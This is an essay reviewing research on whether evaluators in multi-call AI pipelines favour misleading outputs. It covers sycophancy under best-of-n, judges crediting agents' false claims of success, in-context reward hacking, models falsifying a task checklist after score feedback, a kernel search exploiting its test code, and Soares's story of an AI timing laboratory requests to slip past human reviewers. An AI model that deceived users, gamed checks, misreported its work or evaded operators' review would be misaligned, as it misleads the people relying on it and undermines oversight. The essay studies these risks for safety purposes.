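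A pipeline of independent calls has no exploration effect, so the natural comparison for its selector is a random draw from all the candidates. By that standard, Miao and colleagues' division probably understates the effect of selection. Their agents could choose from any round, and the gap was smaller in earlier rounds than in round 10. A random draw from all 100 specifications would therefore have shown a smaller gap than the round 10 average, so more of the final gap would be attributed to selection.

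The AI review passed 86 per cent of the analyses, with no significant difference between the two sides. This rate somewhat overstates the quality of the original analyses, because another agent had already checked each one and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. Passing is also an imprecise standard, since the human experts who reviewed 40 of the analyses agreed with each other only weakly, and their majority verdict matched the AI review on 28. But the reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper gives, so readers of published papers would have the same difficulty judging the analyses.

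### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the *m-value* (short for "multiverse value"), to measure how unusual a reported result is among the results that other sound analyses would have given. It is

m(t₀) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from a chosen distribution of sound analyses, and T(A) is the result of running A on the same data. The formula doubles the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low. Unlike a p-value, which compares the reported result with what the same analysis would give on hypothetical new data, an m-value compares it with what other analyses would give on the same data. If researchers picked the analyses they report at random from the distribution, 5 per cent of m-values would fall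 below 0.05.

In the checkout example, suppose the delivered analysis had the highest result of the twenty. One analysis in twenty was at least that high, so the estimated m-value is 2 × 1/20, or 0.10. With twenty analyses for comparison, the estimated m-value can't be lower than 0.10, so a useful estimate needs many more analyses.

For the immigration question, the researchers pooled more than 6,000 specifications from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts, and kept the 4,392 that passed the AI review. The whole set cost about $100 to produce. In this pool, 71 per cent of the estimates were negative, but the middle 95 per cent ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. About 82 per cent of the time, a pipeline that drew only five specifications at random would have at least one positive estimate to choose.

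The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, and 13.5 per cent were below 0.05, well above the 5 per cent expected from random reporting. The share was 40 per cent among the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7 per cent among the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Differences in method could explain part of the result, since about a fifth of the human analyses used model types absent from the agents' pool.

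An m-value therefore depends on which analyses go into the comparison. The results were fairly stable when the researchers rebuilt the pool with a different agent and model: 93 per cent of the verdicts on whether an analysis fell below 0.05 stayed the same. But a low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because an expert who corrects a mistake that most analysts make will also get an unusual answer.

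Anyone with the data can estimate this statistic, even without the attempt count or the original author's records. The manager could commission a few hundred new analyses of the checkout data and see where the 6 per cent falls among their results.

### How innocent were the agents?

An output is innocent if it was produced without any aim to mislead, and some of these agents' outputs were not innocent. In their strongest prompt, Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and added, "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." In the milder confirmation-seeking prompt, they also asked for the most supportive specification but required the report to describe this approach, so an attentive reader would have been warned. The agents given the standard prompt had no reason to favour either answer.

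Miao and colleagues' agents fall between neutral and deceptive. Miao and colleagues asked them for rigorous analysis and never requested a particular result. But they also gave each agent a strong belief, told it to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible, and began every round with the instruction to "recall your perspective". Like sincere partisans, the agents may not have aimed to mislead, but their prompts pushed their errors in a consistent direction.

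The two studies also differ in the effect of a mere belief, which was modest for Bertran and colleagues' agents and large for Miao and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate, which left their agents less to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues did the same. Their agents also had to fit 100 specifications and were reminded of their beliefs ten times, which gave a belief many more chances to influence the result.

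Neither study ran the decisive test, a pipeline in which neutral agents produce the analyses and a separate evaluator chooses among them, but each supplies evidence about part of it. On the election surveys, Bertran and colleagues' agents produced widely scattered p-values under every prompt, including the neutral one, so a filter that kept only analyses supporting the hypothesis would have had many to choose from. Miao and colleagues' reviews suggest that a reader of the chosen report would seldom find anything wrong with it.

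### The best of 27 chatbots

A simple score can mislead, just as a statistical analysis can, when the number of attempts isn't disclosed. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

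Each score may be a fair estimate from real votes, but the highest of several tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the winner's curse. To see whether this could affect rankings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that difference may have been real.

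The paper is inconsistent about how much a company can gain. One passage describes a simulated increase of about 100 points from ten versions, and another describes about 50 points from twenty. The error margins allow a rough estimate of the gain from luck alone. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of 21 points, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average. Versions usually differ in quality, so private testing also helps a company find a better model. Users benefit if the company releases the winning version, but Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee this.

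The companies had an obvious interest in a high score, so this was not innocent selection. Singh and several of her co-authors disclosed that they also had an interest, since they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. But the result of their test with two copies did not depend on a dishonest model or voter. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could have discounted it. The leaderboard showed the score with a margin of error calculated as if there had been only one attempt.

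## Do the evaluators in use favour misleading outputs?

When a program chooses between candidates in an automated pipeline, only tests can show whether it tends to select ones that look better than they are, whereas a company that publishes the best of 27 scores knows what it is choosing. Researchers have looked for this tendency in automated research systems, models trained on human ratings and models instructed to act as judges.

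### Five experiments with reversed scores

In their score-reversal experiment, Luo and colleagues tested what makes an automated research system pick one experiment over another for its paper. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The data included a training set, from which a method learns, a validation set, on which researchers compare versions of the method, and the test set for the final check.

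The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each supplied 20 research projects on this task. From each project, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets, and had the system choose the best one ten times. They then reversed only the test scores and repeated the choice. A system that relied on training and validation scores would have chosen as before.

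| Rank in training and validation | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% | 8% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 mostly chose either the best experiment in training or the one that now had the highest test score. Agent Laboratory moved in the same direction but still chose the best experiment in training more often than any other. The AI Scientist v2 compares all the candidates side by side, while Agent Laboratory gives each one a separate score between 0 and 1. A striking test result may stand out more in a direct comparison, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

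Choosing a method by its test score tends to inflate the reported score, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose five methods are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set of 100 examples, each score is typically off by 4 or 5 points, and the highest of the five averages about 75 per cent. A system that picks the highest scorer and reports its score will therefore overstate the method's accuracy by about 5 points on average. If the system chose on validation scores and then used the test set once, the reported score would be right on average.

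This experiment used 10,000 test examples, so luck would add only about half a point. The experiment therefore shows that the selectors respond to test scores, but not how much they inflate results in real research. Mistakes are probably the larger danger. A selector that follows the test score will pick a method that does far better on the test set than in training, even though a careful researcher would suspect a bug.

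Such mistakes do occur. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test data, so that no sound method could be expected to score above 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100 per cent in three of those. In these five runs it had replaced the full dataset with a smaller sample or a made-up dataset, and it did not always mention this in its papers. A selector that favoured high test scores would have ranked these runs above the honest ones.

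The same systems did not seem to choose measures to make their results look better. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy and mislabelled the data so that one came out lower. With the measures listed in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, even though it gave the lower accuracy in ten of them. With the order switched, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, using its own measures instead. The researchers found that the choices were arbitrary but found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

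This combination is close to what system-level deception requires, because the systems favoured flattering results when choosing among experiments but not when choosing what to measure. However, the preference also appeared in the choice of datasets. When the prompt listed the best known score for each of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its picks from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18 per cent when the prompt left the scores out. The evidence also comes from only two systems, one artificial task and models from 2025.

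### Answers that agree with the user

Many evaluators learn from human ratings, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether best-of-n increases sycophancy. They drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and picked the best with the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

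Choosing answers with the ordinary preference model made some kinds of sycophancy less common than picking answers at random did. The chosen answers were less swayed by a user's suggested answer and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the model consistently chose even less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was given.

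A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to agree with them convincingly. With 4,096 answers to choose from, a perfect selector would have found a truthful one for about three-quarters of the most difficult misconceptions, while the preference model found one for about a quarter. Sharma and colleagues also report that the preference model preferred a sycophantic answer to a plain correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the bias, because each sycophantic answer was the winner among 4,096 and the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the preference model usually chose it, although on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45 per cent of the time.

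Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how selection can reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others. For any one prompt, they prove that

change in agreement rate = n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹)

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than that answer. The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have high values of Uⁿ⁻¹. For large n, this means that they are over-represented among the very highest-scoring answers. Suppose 60 per cent of the answers in the top tenth agree with the user, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. A single draw then agrees 24 per cent of the time, but the highest-scoring of 16 draws agrees 53 per cent of the time.

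Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n with an ordinary model. As n grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

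An evaluator can therefore make answers more truthful overall while misleading people who hold certain false beliefs. The errors these people see all support what they already think, and drawing more candidates misleads them more. A developer who looked only at average truthfulness would see an improvement.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

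Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, since many users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human preferences. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

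| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly favoured responses that supported a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share its misconception. This would fit Chatbot Arena, whose users vote on answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

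The instructions given to a judge model can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using each of 20 such sets of instructions and, for comparison, instructions that favoured the opposite quality. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original instructions and 36.9 per cent with their opposites, and it was higher with the originals in all 20 pairs.

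The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce the effect. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also changed the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence of what the same instructions would do in a pipeline that merely ranks finished answers.

### How agreeable examples affect beliefs

Unlike most of these studies, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) measured what people come to believe. It asked 557 participants to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed each participant more examples. In one version, it chose examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12. These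 also obeyed the real rule, so everything the participant saw was true.

Such examples can mislead even a perfectly rational person who takes them for a fair sample. Suppose a participant thinks that "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely, and that only one in ten examples of the broader rule would go up by two. Each example like 8-10-12 then multiplies the odds of the narrower rule by ten. After two of them the participant is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, whereas someone who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would have learned nothing from them.

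With random examples, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent with examples chosen to fit their guesses and 5.9 per cent with the chatbot's default behaviour. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. More participants dropped out when the examples were random, which may have affected the comparison.

The chatbot in this experiment produced each example to fit the user's theory, and no evaluator discarded any. But a pipeline could show the user much the same thing by the *unrepresentative truths* route, drawing many true examples and keeping only those that matched the user's theory.

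### Persuasive arguments with and without an opponent

Selecting the most persuasive argument can help or harm the reader, depending on whether anyone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the models advising them could read. In a *consultancy*, one model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In a *debate*, two models argued for opposite answers. Many of the advisers used best-of-n, in which a preference model picked the candidate argument most likely to persuade.

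More persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the model defending the right answer had an advantage, which grew as both sides became more persuasive. In consultancies, selection helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve when arguing for a falsehood.

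| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These are the shares of right answers when the advisers picked the best of 16 arguments. Even a consultant selected for persuasiveness was better than no adviser. The debates also depended on a tool that marked which quotations from the story were genuine. Without it, a model could have invented its evidence.

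*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) builds on the debate result and argues that persuasion may be a better training target than known right answers, which models tend to memorise. That argument doesn't extend to a pipeline that delivers a single report, because such a pipeline is more like a consultancy than a debate. However, the researchers in the experiment had told half of the consultants to defend a wrong answer, so a pipeline of neutral calls would give its selector fewer persuasive falsehoods to choose from.

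### Reports that sound finished

An agent that fails at a task can admit it or report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or refunding an order. A database showed what each agent had done. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a claim of success, 753 ended with an admission of failure or something similar, and the rest were unclear.

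Five judge models then read a sample of the transcripts. Advani compared false claims of success with real successes, and found that the best combination of judge and prompt gave the false claim a worse score in only 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When both runs had failed, the judges gave the honest run the worse score in 70 to 82 per cent of pairs. Confident closing language made runs look more complete to the judges, whether or not the agent had done the work. In a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message, judges seemed to treat a longer series of actions as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than the judges on the customer-service transcripts, so those transcripts contained better clues than the ones the judges relied on.

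An admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so Advani is partly unfair to describe the low scores for honest failures as a sign that the judges get things backwards. The problem arises when a pipeline acts on those scores. Suppose a filter passes every run reported as a success and drops every run reported as a failure. Leaving out the unclear cases, the share of failed runs improves from 14 to 7 per cent. But the share of runs with a false claim of success rises slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 per cent, because the filter has removed only the admitted failures, which would have misled nobody.

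On harder tasks the same filter does much more damage. If 10 runs in 100 succeed, 40 fail but claim success and 50 admit failure, the filter doubles both the success rate, from 10 to 20 per cent, and the share of false claims, from 40 to 80 per cent.

Filtering out uncertain answers has a similar effect. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. On those figures, an evaluator that dropped every hedged answer would lower the share of wrong answers from about 44 to 40 per cent. But about a quarter of the wrong answers carried a hedge that might have warned the reader. With the hedged answers gone, the share of answers that are both wrong and unhedged would rise from about 33 to 40 per cent.

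Judge models seem to give hedged answers lower scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven gave higher average scores to confident answers than to hedged ones with similar content. The difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.30 points and was greatest for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the seven. In one pair, the hedged answer described Big-O notation (which expresses how an algorithm's running time grows) as "mainly" about the worst case. The confident answer left out "mainly", which made it less accurate because the notation can also describe average cases.

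Better instructions may help evaluators pass fewer failures. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used a small judge model that passed 17.3 per cent of failed customer-service runs with generic instructions and 11.5 per cent with instructions refined against runs whose outcomes were known. The difference was three runs, so it could easily be chance. The judge rejected most failures with either set of instructions.

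Some judges do very well. *EvilGenie* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for reward hacking in solutions to programming-contest problems. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers knew, missed nothing. It had a specific fault to look for and a short program to read, whereas Advani's judges had to infer from a conversation whether something had happened in a database. *EvilGenie* also cites much weaker results from judges on larger codebases.

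### Established, mixed and unmeasured

Studies have shown a bias toward misleading outputs in selectors that see test scores, at least in the two research systems tested, and in several model judges that assess whether an agent has finished its work. Those judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. No comparable test covers the current models.

Evaluators trained on human preferences often make answers more truthful, but they favour answers that agree with the user on a substantial minority of questions where the user is mistaken. Evaluators that reward persuasiveness have made judges less accurate when only one side argued and more accurate when two sides did.

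Test suites accept some wrong programs, as the hidden tests of Stroebl and of Rykhtik showed, but nobody has shown that they favour wrong programs over right ones.

None of these studies measured a filter for definite answers like the one in the checkout example. People who make the final choice among a pipeline's outputs are also largely untested. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who had crowd-workers compare corrections that included explanations with convincing sycophantic answers, without looking anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

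## How elaborate can the misleading behaviour become?

The misleading results so far have been simple: a program with a bug, a lucky analysis, a report without caveats. A scheming agent, one that pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, could do more. In the checkout example, it might count the new page's orders twice, adjust the monthly totals to match, leave out the comparison with payment records that would expose the difference, and prepare an explanation in case the manager asked. Selection could produce the same result only if innocent calls sometimes wrote it by accident, and selection can make a rare accident more frequent only up to a limit.

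### The limit on a single selection

Let p be the chance that one call produces an output of some particular kind, such as a report that hides the doubled orders in all of these ways. Best-of-n can deliver such a report only if at least one of the n candidates is of that kind. The chance of this is at most the sum of the n separate chances, so

chance of delivery with best-of-n ≤ n × p

The proof assumes nothing about the evaluator, which could even be malicious, and it doesn't require the candidates to be independent.

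For blind retries, let a be the evaluator's overall pass rate. The pipeline delivers the rare report on attempt k only if the first k − 1 candidates fail and the next one is of the rare kind, which has probability at most (1 − a)^(k−1) × p. Adding this up over every possible attempt gives

chance of delivery with retrying ≤ p / a

Since 1/a is the average number of attempts, both limits equal p multiplied by the average number of candidates drawn. Quantilizers, a proposed design for cautious AI systems, rely on a similar limit.

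The table shows the worst case for best-of-100 with independent candidates, in which the evaluator always prefers the misleading kind of output.

| Chance per call | Highest chance of delivery with best-of-100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Selection can therefore turn a common error into the usual result, but an elaborate deception that a single call writes once in a trillion times stays rare. Selecting from 1,000 candidates raises its chance to at most one in a billion. A company running this pipeline a million times a day would deliver the deception at most about once every three years, which is far from systematic.

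The limit depends on how often the calls already produce the behaviour, and this probability, p, varies with the model and the prompt. If a model writes a concealing report once in 100 times, best-of-100 selection may be enough to make such reports the norm. Simple outputs could also cause serious harm within the limit. For example, leaving out a warning takes no coordination, and models do it often.

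### Twenty small selections

An outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance can result from steps that are each common. Imagine a report with twenty passages, each of which could reveal the doubled orders. For any one passage, a call has a one-in-four chance of writing a version that hides them, for innocent reasons such as rounding a figure or cutting a table to save space. The chance that all twenty passages hide them is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

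A pipeline that draws 80 complete reports and picks one can raise that chance at most 80-fold. But the same 80 calls could instead write four versions of each of 20 passages, with the evaluator choosing a version before the pipeline moves on. Each choice then has a fourfold limit, given the passages already kept. These limits multiply, so the total factor can be as large as 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

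The actual increase is smaller, because a one in four chance can quadruple only by becoming a certainty. If the evaluator always picks a hiding version when it has one, each step outputs one with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 per cent. All twenty steps do so in about one in 2,000 reports, roughly 550 million times as often as without selection. With sixteen versions of each passage, the chance that all twenty do so rises to 82 per cent.

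These figures require an evaluator that favours concealment at every step. The next table shows what happens with four versions when it doesn't.

| Evaluator's preference | Chance that all twenty passages hide the problem |
|---|---|
| Favours hiding at all twenty steps | 1 in 2,000 |
| Favours it at nineteen, opposes it at one | 1 in 350,000 |
| Favours it at ten, indifferent at ten | 1 in 47 million |
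| Indifferent at all twenty | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

An evaluator can consistently favour passages that conceal an error without valuing concealment. A preference for tidy passages would be enough, because mismatched figures make a passage look untidy. The finished report might contain no trace of the error and look as if someone had planned it, even though only the evaluator's preference for tidiness connected the passages.

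Stepwise selection can produce a consistent slant, but it would keep an early step that helps the deception only later by luck, unless the evaluator can judge how useful that step will be. For example, a human fraudster may admit a small mistake early on to win trust for a large lie later. An evaluator that judges each passage as it comes would probably reject the admission, because all it has to judge at that point is a report that starts with a mistake.

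### Feedback between attempts

Feedback also loosens the limit by changing p itself. An output that was almost impossible at first may become likely once the prompt contains an earlier attempt and its score.

In 2024 researchers began to describe *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model learns to satisfy an evaluator within a single task, with no change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge. The author rewrote each college application essay five times, and the judge gave the author comments and a score after each version. Human annotators scored the essays with the same marking guide, each seeing only one version of any essay.

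With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators', and by the last version the annotators thought the essays were getting worse. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores rose steadily. The gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was smaller for GPT-4.

The inflated scores depended on the history that the judge had read, although they look like the result of an author learning to fool it. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones, so the essays contained nothing that fooled the model in general. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues found a judge that came to score too leniently, which is a milder problem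 than an author that learns to deceive.

A second experiment from that year did produce concealment. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a checklist of research tasks, some of them unfinished, and told them it was too late to finish. A model could score highly only by editing the checklist to make the user think the work was complete. GPT-4o mini never did so in 10,000 independent attempts. When the researchers gave the model its low score after each attempt and asked it to reflect on how to improve, it falsified the checklist in 2 per cent of runs. For other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent.

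Blind retries are very unlikely to have produced this. An event that never happens in 10,000 attempts probably has a chance below 0.03 per cent per attempt. Under the n-fold limit, ten blind attempts would then raise the chance to 0.3 per cent at most, and reaching 2 per cent would take at least 67.

But these outputs were not always innocent. In one transcript, from a model that the researchers had already trained on milder tasks, the first attempt honestly reported that the checklist was incomplete. The model then reflected on its score, planned to lie, and lied. In other cases the model seemed to be trying to help by finishing the remaining tasks, despite the instruction that it was too late. Feedback therefore makes rare behaviour more common partly by revealing what the evaluator rewards, so the model can aim for it. The task was also unusually harsh, since no honest answer could score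 well. A year after these 2024 models, *EvilGenie* observed explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

### The search that found a flaw in its own tests

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a pipeline that writes *kernels*, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The company reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the check for correct answers.

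The pipeline uses *evolutionary search*, keeping the best candidates and asking for new ones based on them. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a revised version. Each prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. Several language models together propose eight new kernels. Model judges pick the four most likely to work, and the pipeline runs those on a graphics chip. The results go into an archive, which supplies the examples for the next round.

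A kernel that gets round the correctness check can look both correct and very fast. Such a pipeline would put it at the end of the list, as the best example to learn from. The exploit needs to turn up only once, because later calls could then copy it and improve it. If one candidate in 1,000 finds it by chance, a search with ten rounds of eight candidates has about an 8 per cent chance of finding it. Over 200 tasks, that would be about 15 discoveries. The search would preserve the exploit whether or not any call had meant to cheat.

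When Lange and colleagues ran the revised pipeline on 200 tasks from KernelBench, an existing benchmark, its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the standard versions. After they excluded more than 80 tasks with design flaws, the average fell to 1.49.

They call some of the excluded kernels "cheating", but two of their examples give right answers. One task was a long calculation that, near its end, applied softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to one, to a list with a single entry. The result of that step is always 1, so the earlier steps don't affect the answer. The kernel used that constant and ran 124 times as fast as the standard version. In the other task, the standard version multiplied matrices inefficiently, and a kernel that did it efficiently was 51 times as fast. Both speedups are real, but a reader who took them as typical of the pipeline's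 skill would be badly misled. They are *unrepresentative truths*, whereas the memory exploit was a *favoured error*.

Selection still helped when the tests were better. On a new benchmark with more varied checks, the same kind of search found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard ones, though some of the gains disappeared when the input size changed.

### Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness"

In the CUDA case, one accidental discovery was enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a capable AI could arrive at deception by combining many steps, none of them deceptive. His target was the plan of training an AI not to have deceptive thoughts. The argument has four premises:

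1. Whether deceiving the operators would help an AI reach its current goal is a fact about the world, not a property of the AI's thoughts.
2. An AI that can do difficult research needs general methods of thinking, such as simplifying a problem, restating it in another form, or finding out why a task has stalled.
3. These methods can combine in new ways, and some combinations will take advantage of the fact in the first premise even though no single step looks deceptive.
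4. Training can make an AI avoid thoughts that its trainers recognise as deceptive, but it can't remove the general methods without crippling the AI.

He concludes that such training may seem to work on a weak AI but fail once the AI gets better at combining what it knows.

Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because the human operators stop to read them. Training has blocked any thought about avoiding the operators' review, so the part of the AI studying the delays keeps stalling. Another part, which unblocks stalled work, translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections and solves it like a routing puzzle. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests before the long one. This gets the AI past its reviewers, and the trained block doesn't prevent it because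 the block never applied to network puzzles.

Soares calls the story fanciful and claims only that any set of tools powerful enough for the research will have some weakness of this kind. His argument supports the third premise less firmly than an experiment would, because it shows that dangerous combinations may exist but not how often an AI would find one.

The replies below the essay mostly dispute how its premises fit together. One commenter proposed giving the AI an explicit desire to be honest that it would endorse on reflection. It would then use its intelligence to look for plans that might turn out to be deceptive, and avoid them. This answers the first premise, because deception would no longer serve the AI's goals. Soares accepts that this would work in principle, but the commenters disagree over whether training can produce such a desire. A critic replied that an AI might need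 to be quite capable before it could hold such a goal stably, and by then it would already be dangerous. Another worry was that an AI with firm goals might refuse correction if those goals were slightly wrong.

A second proposal was a detector that marks down deceptive plans, including plans to evade the detector. The commenter who suggested it reasoned that an AI averse to such plans would not search for loopholes and could find them only by chance. If so, something like the n-fold limit would apply, and rare loopholes would stay rare. But the commenter also recognised that a capable AI uses broad search methods for ordinary reasons, and these could take it into situations where the detector had never worked.

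Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, thought the story showed an AI failing to understand the consequences of its actions. He added that many researchers hope to train AI systems to report their reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Soares replied that the AI in his story could fully understand its reasoning and still have no motive to report it.

### One reasoner and many calls

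Soares's argument resembles the case against multi-call pipelines, because in both, parts that aren't deceptive can form a deceptive whole. But his AI is a single flexible reasoner. It pursues one goal throughout, notices when something blocks it, and applies what it learns in one part of its thinking to another. It can take a step that achieves nothing by itself, such as redrawing the problem as a network, because of what that step makes possible later.

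A pipeline of separate calls does none of this by default. Each call sees only its own prompt, and the evaluator's preference is the nearest thing the pipeline has to a goal. If the evaluator judges one step at a time, it discards steps that look useless, even those that would have led to a useful result later.

A simple pipeline could still find the same trick as the AI in the story. Suppose it schedules requests to the laboratory by trying five weekdays and twenty positions in the queue, and keeps whichever slot gets the fastest approval. There are 100 combinations, so the slot in which operators read least carefully has p = 1/100, and the search will soon find it. None of the calls needs any information about the operators. The limit depends on how rare a choice is among the candidates the pipeline draws, not on how clever the choice looks to an outsider.

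The two systems would respond differently to new circumstances. If the operators changed their working hours, the reasoner could work out the new weak point from the information it had about them, whereas the pipeline would have to repeat its search. If a manager asked why the requests always arrived on Fridays, the reasoner could invent a cover story consistent with everything it had said before. The pipeline would pass the question to a fresh call that had no information about the pattern and might well answer honestly.

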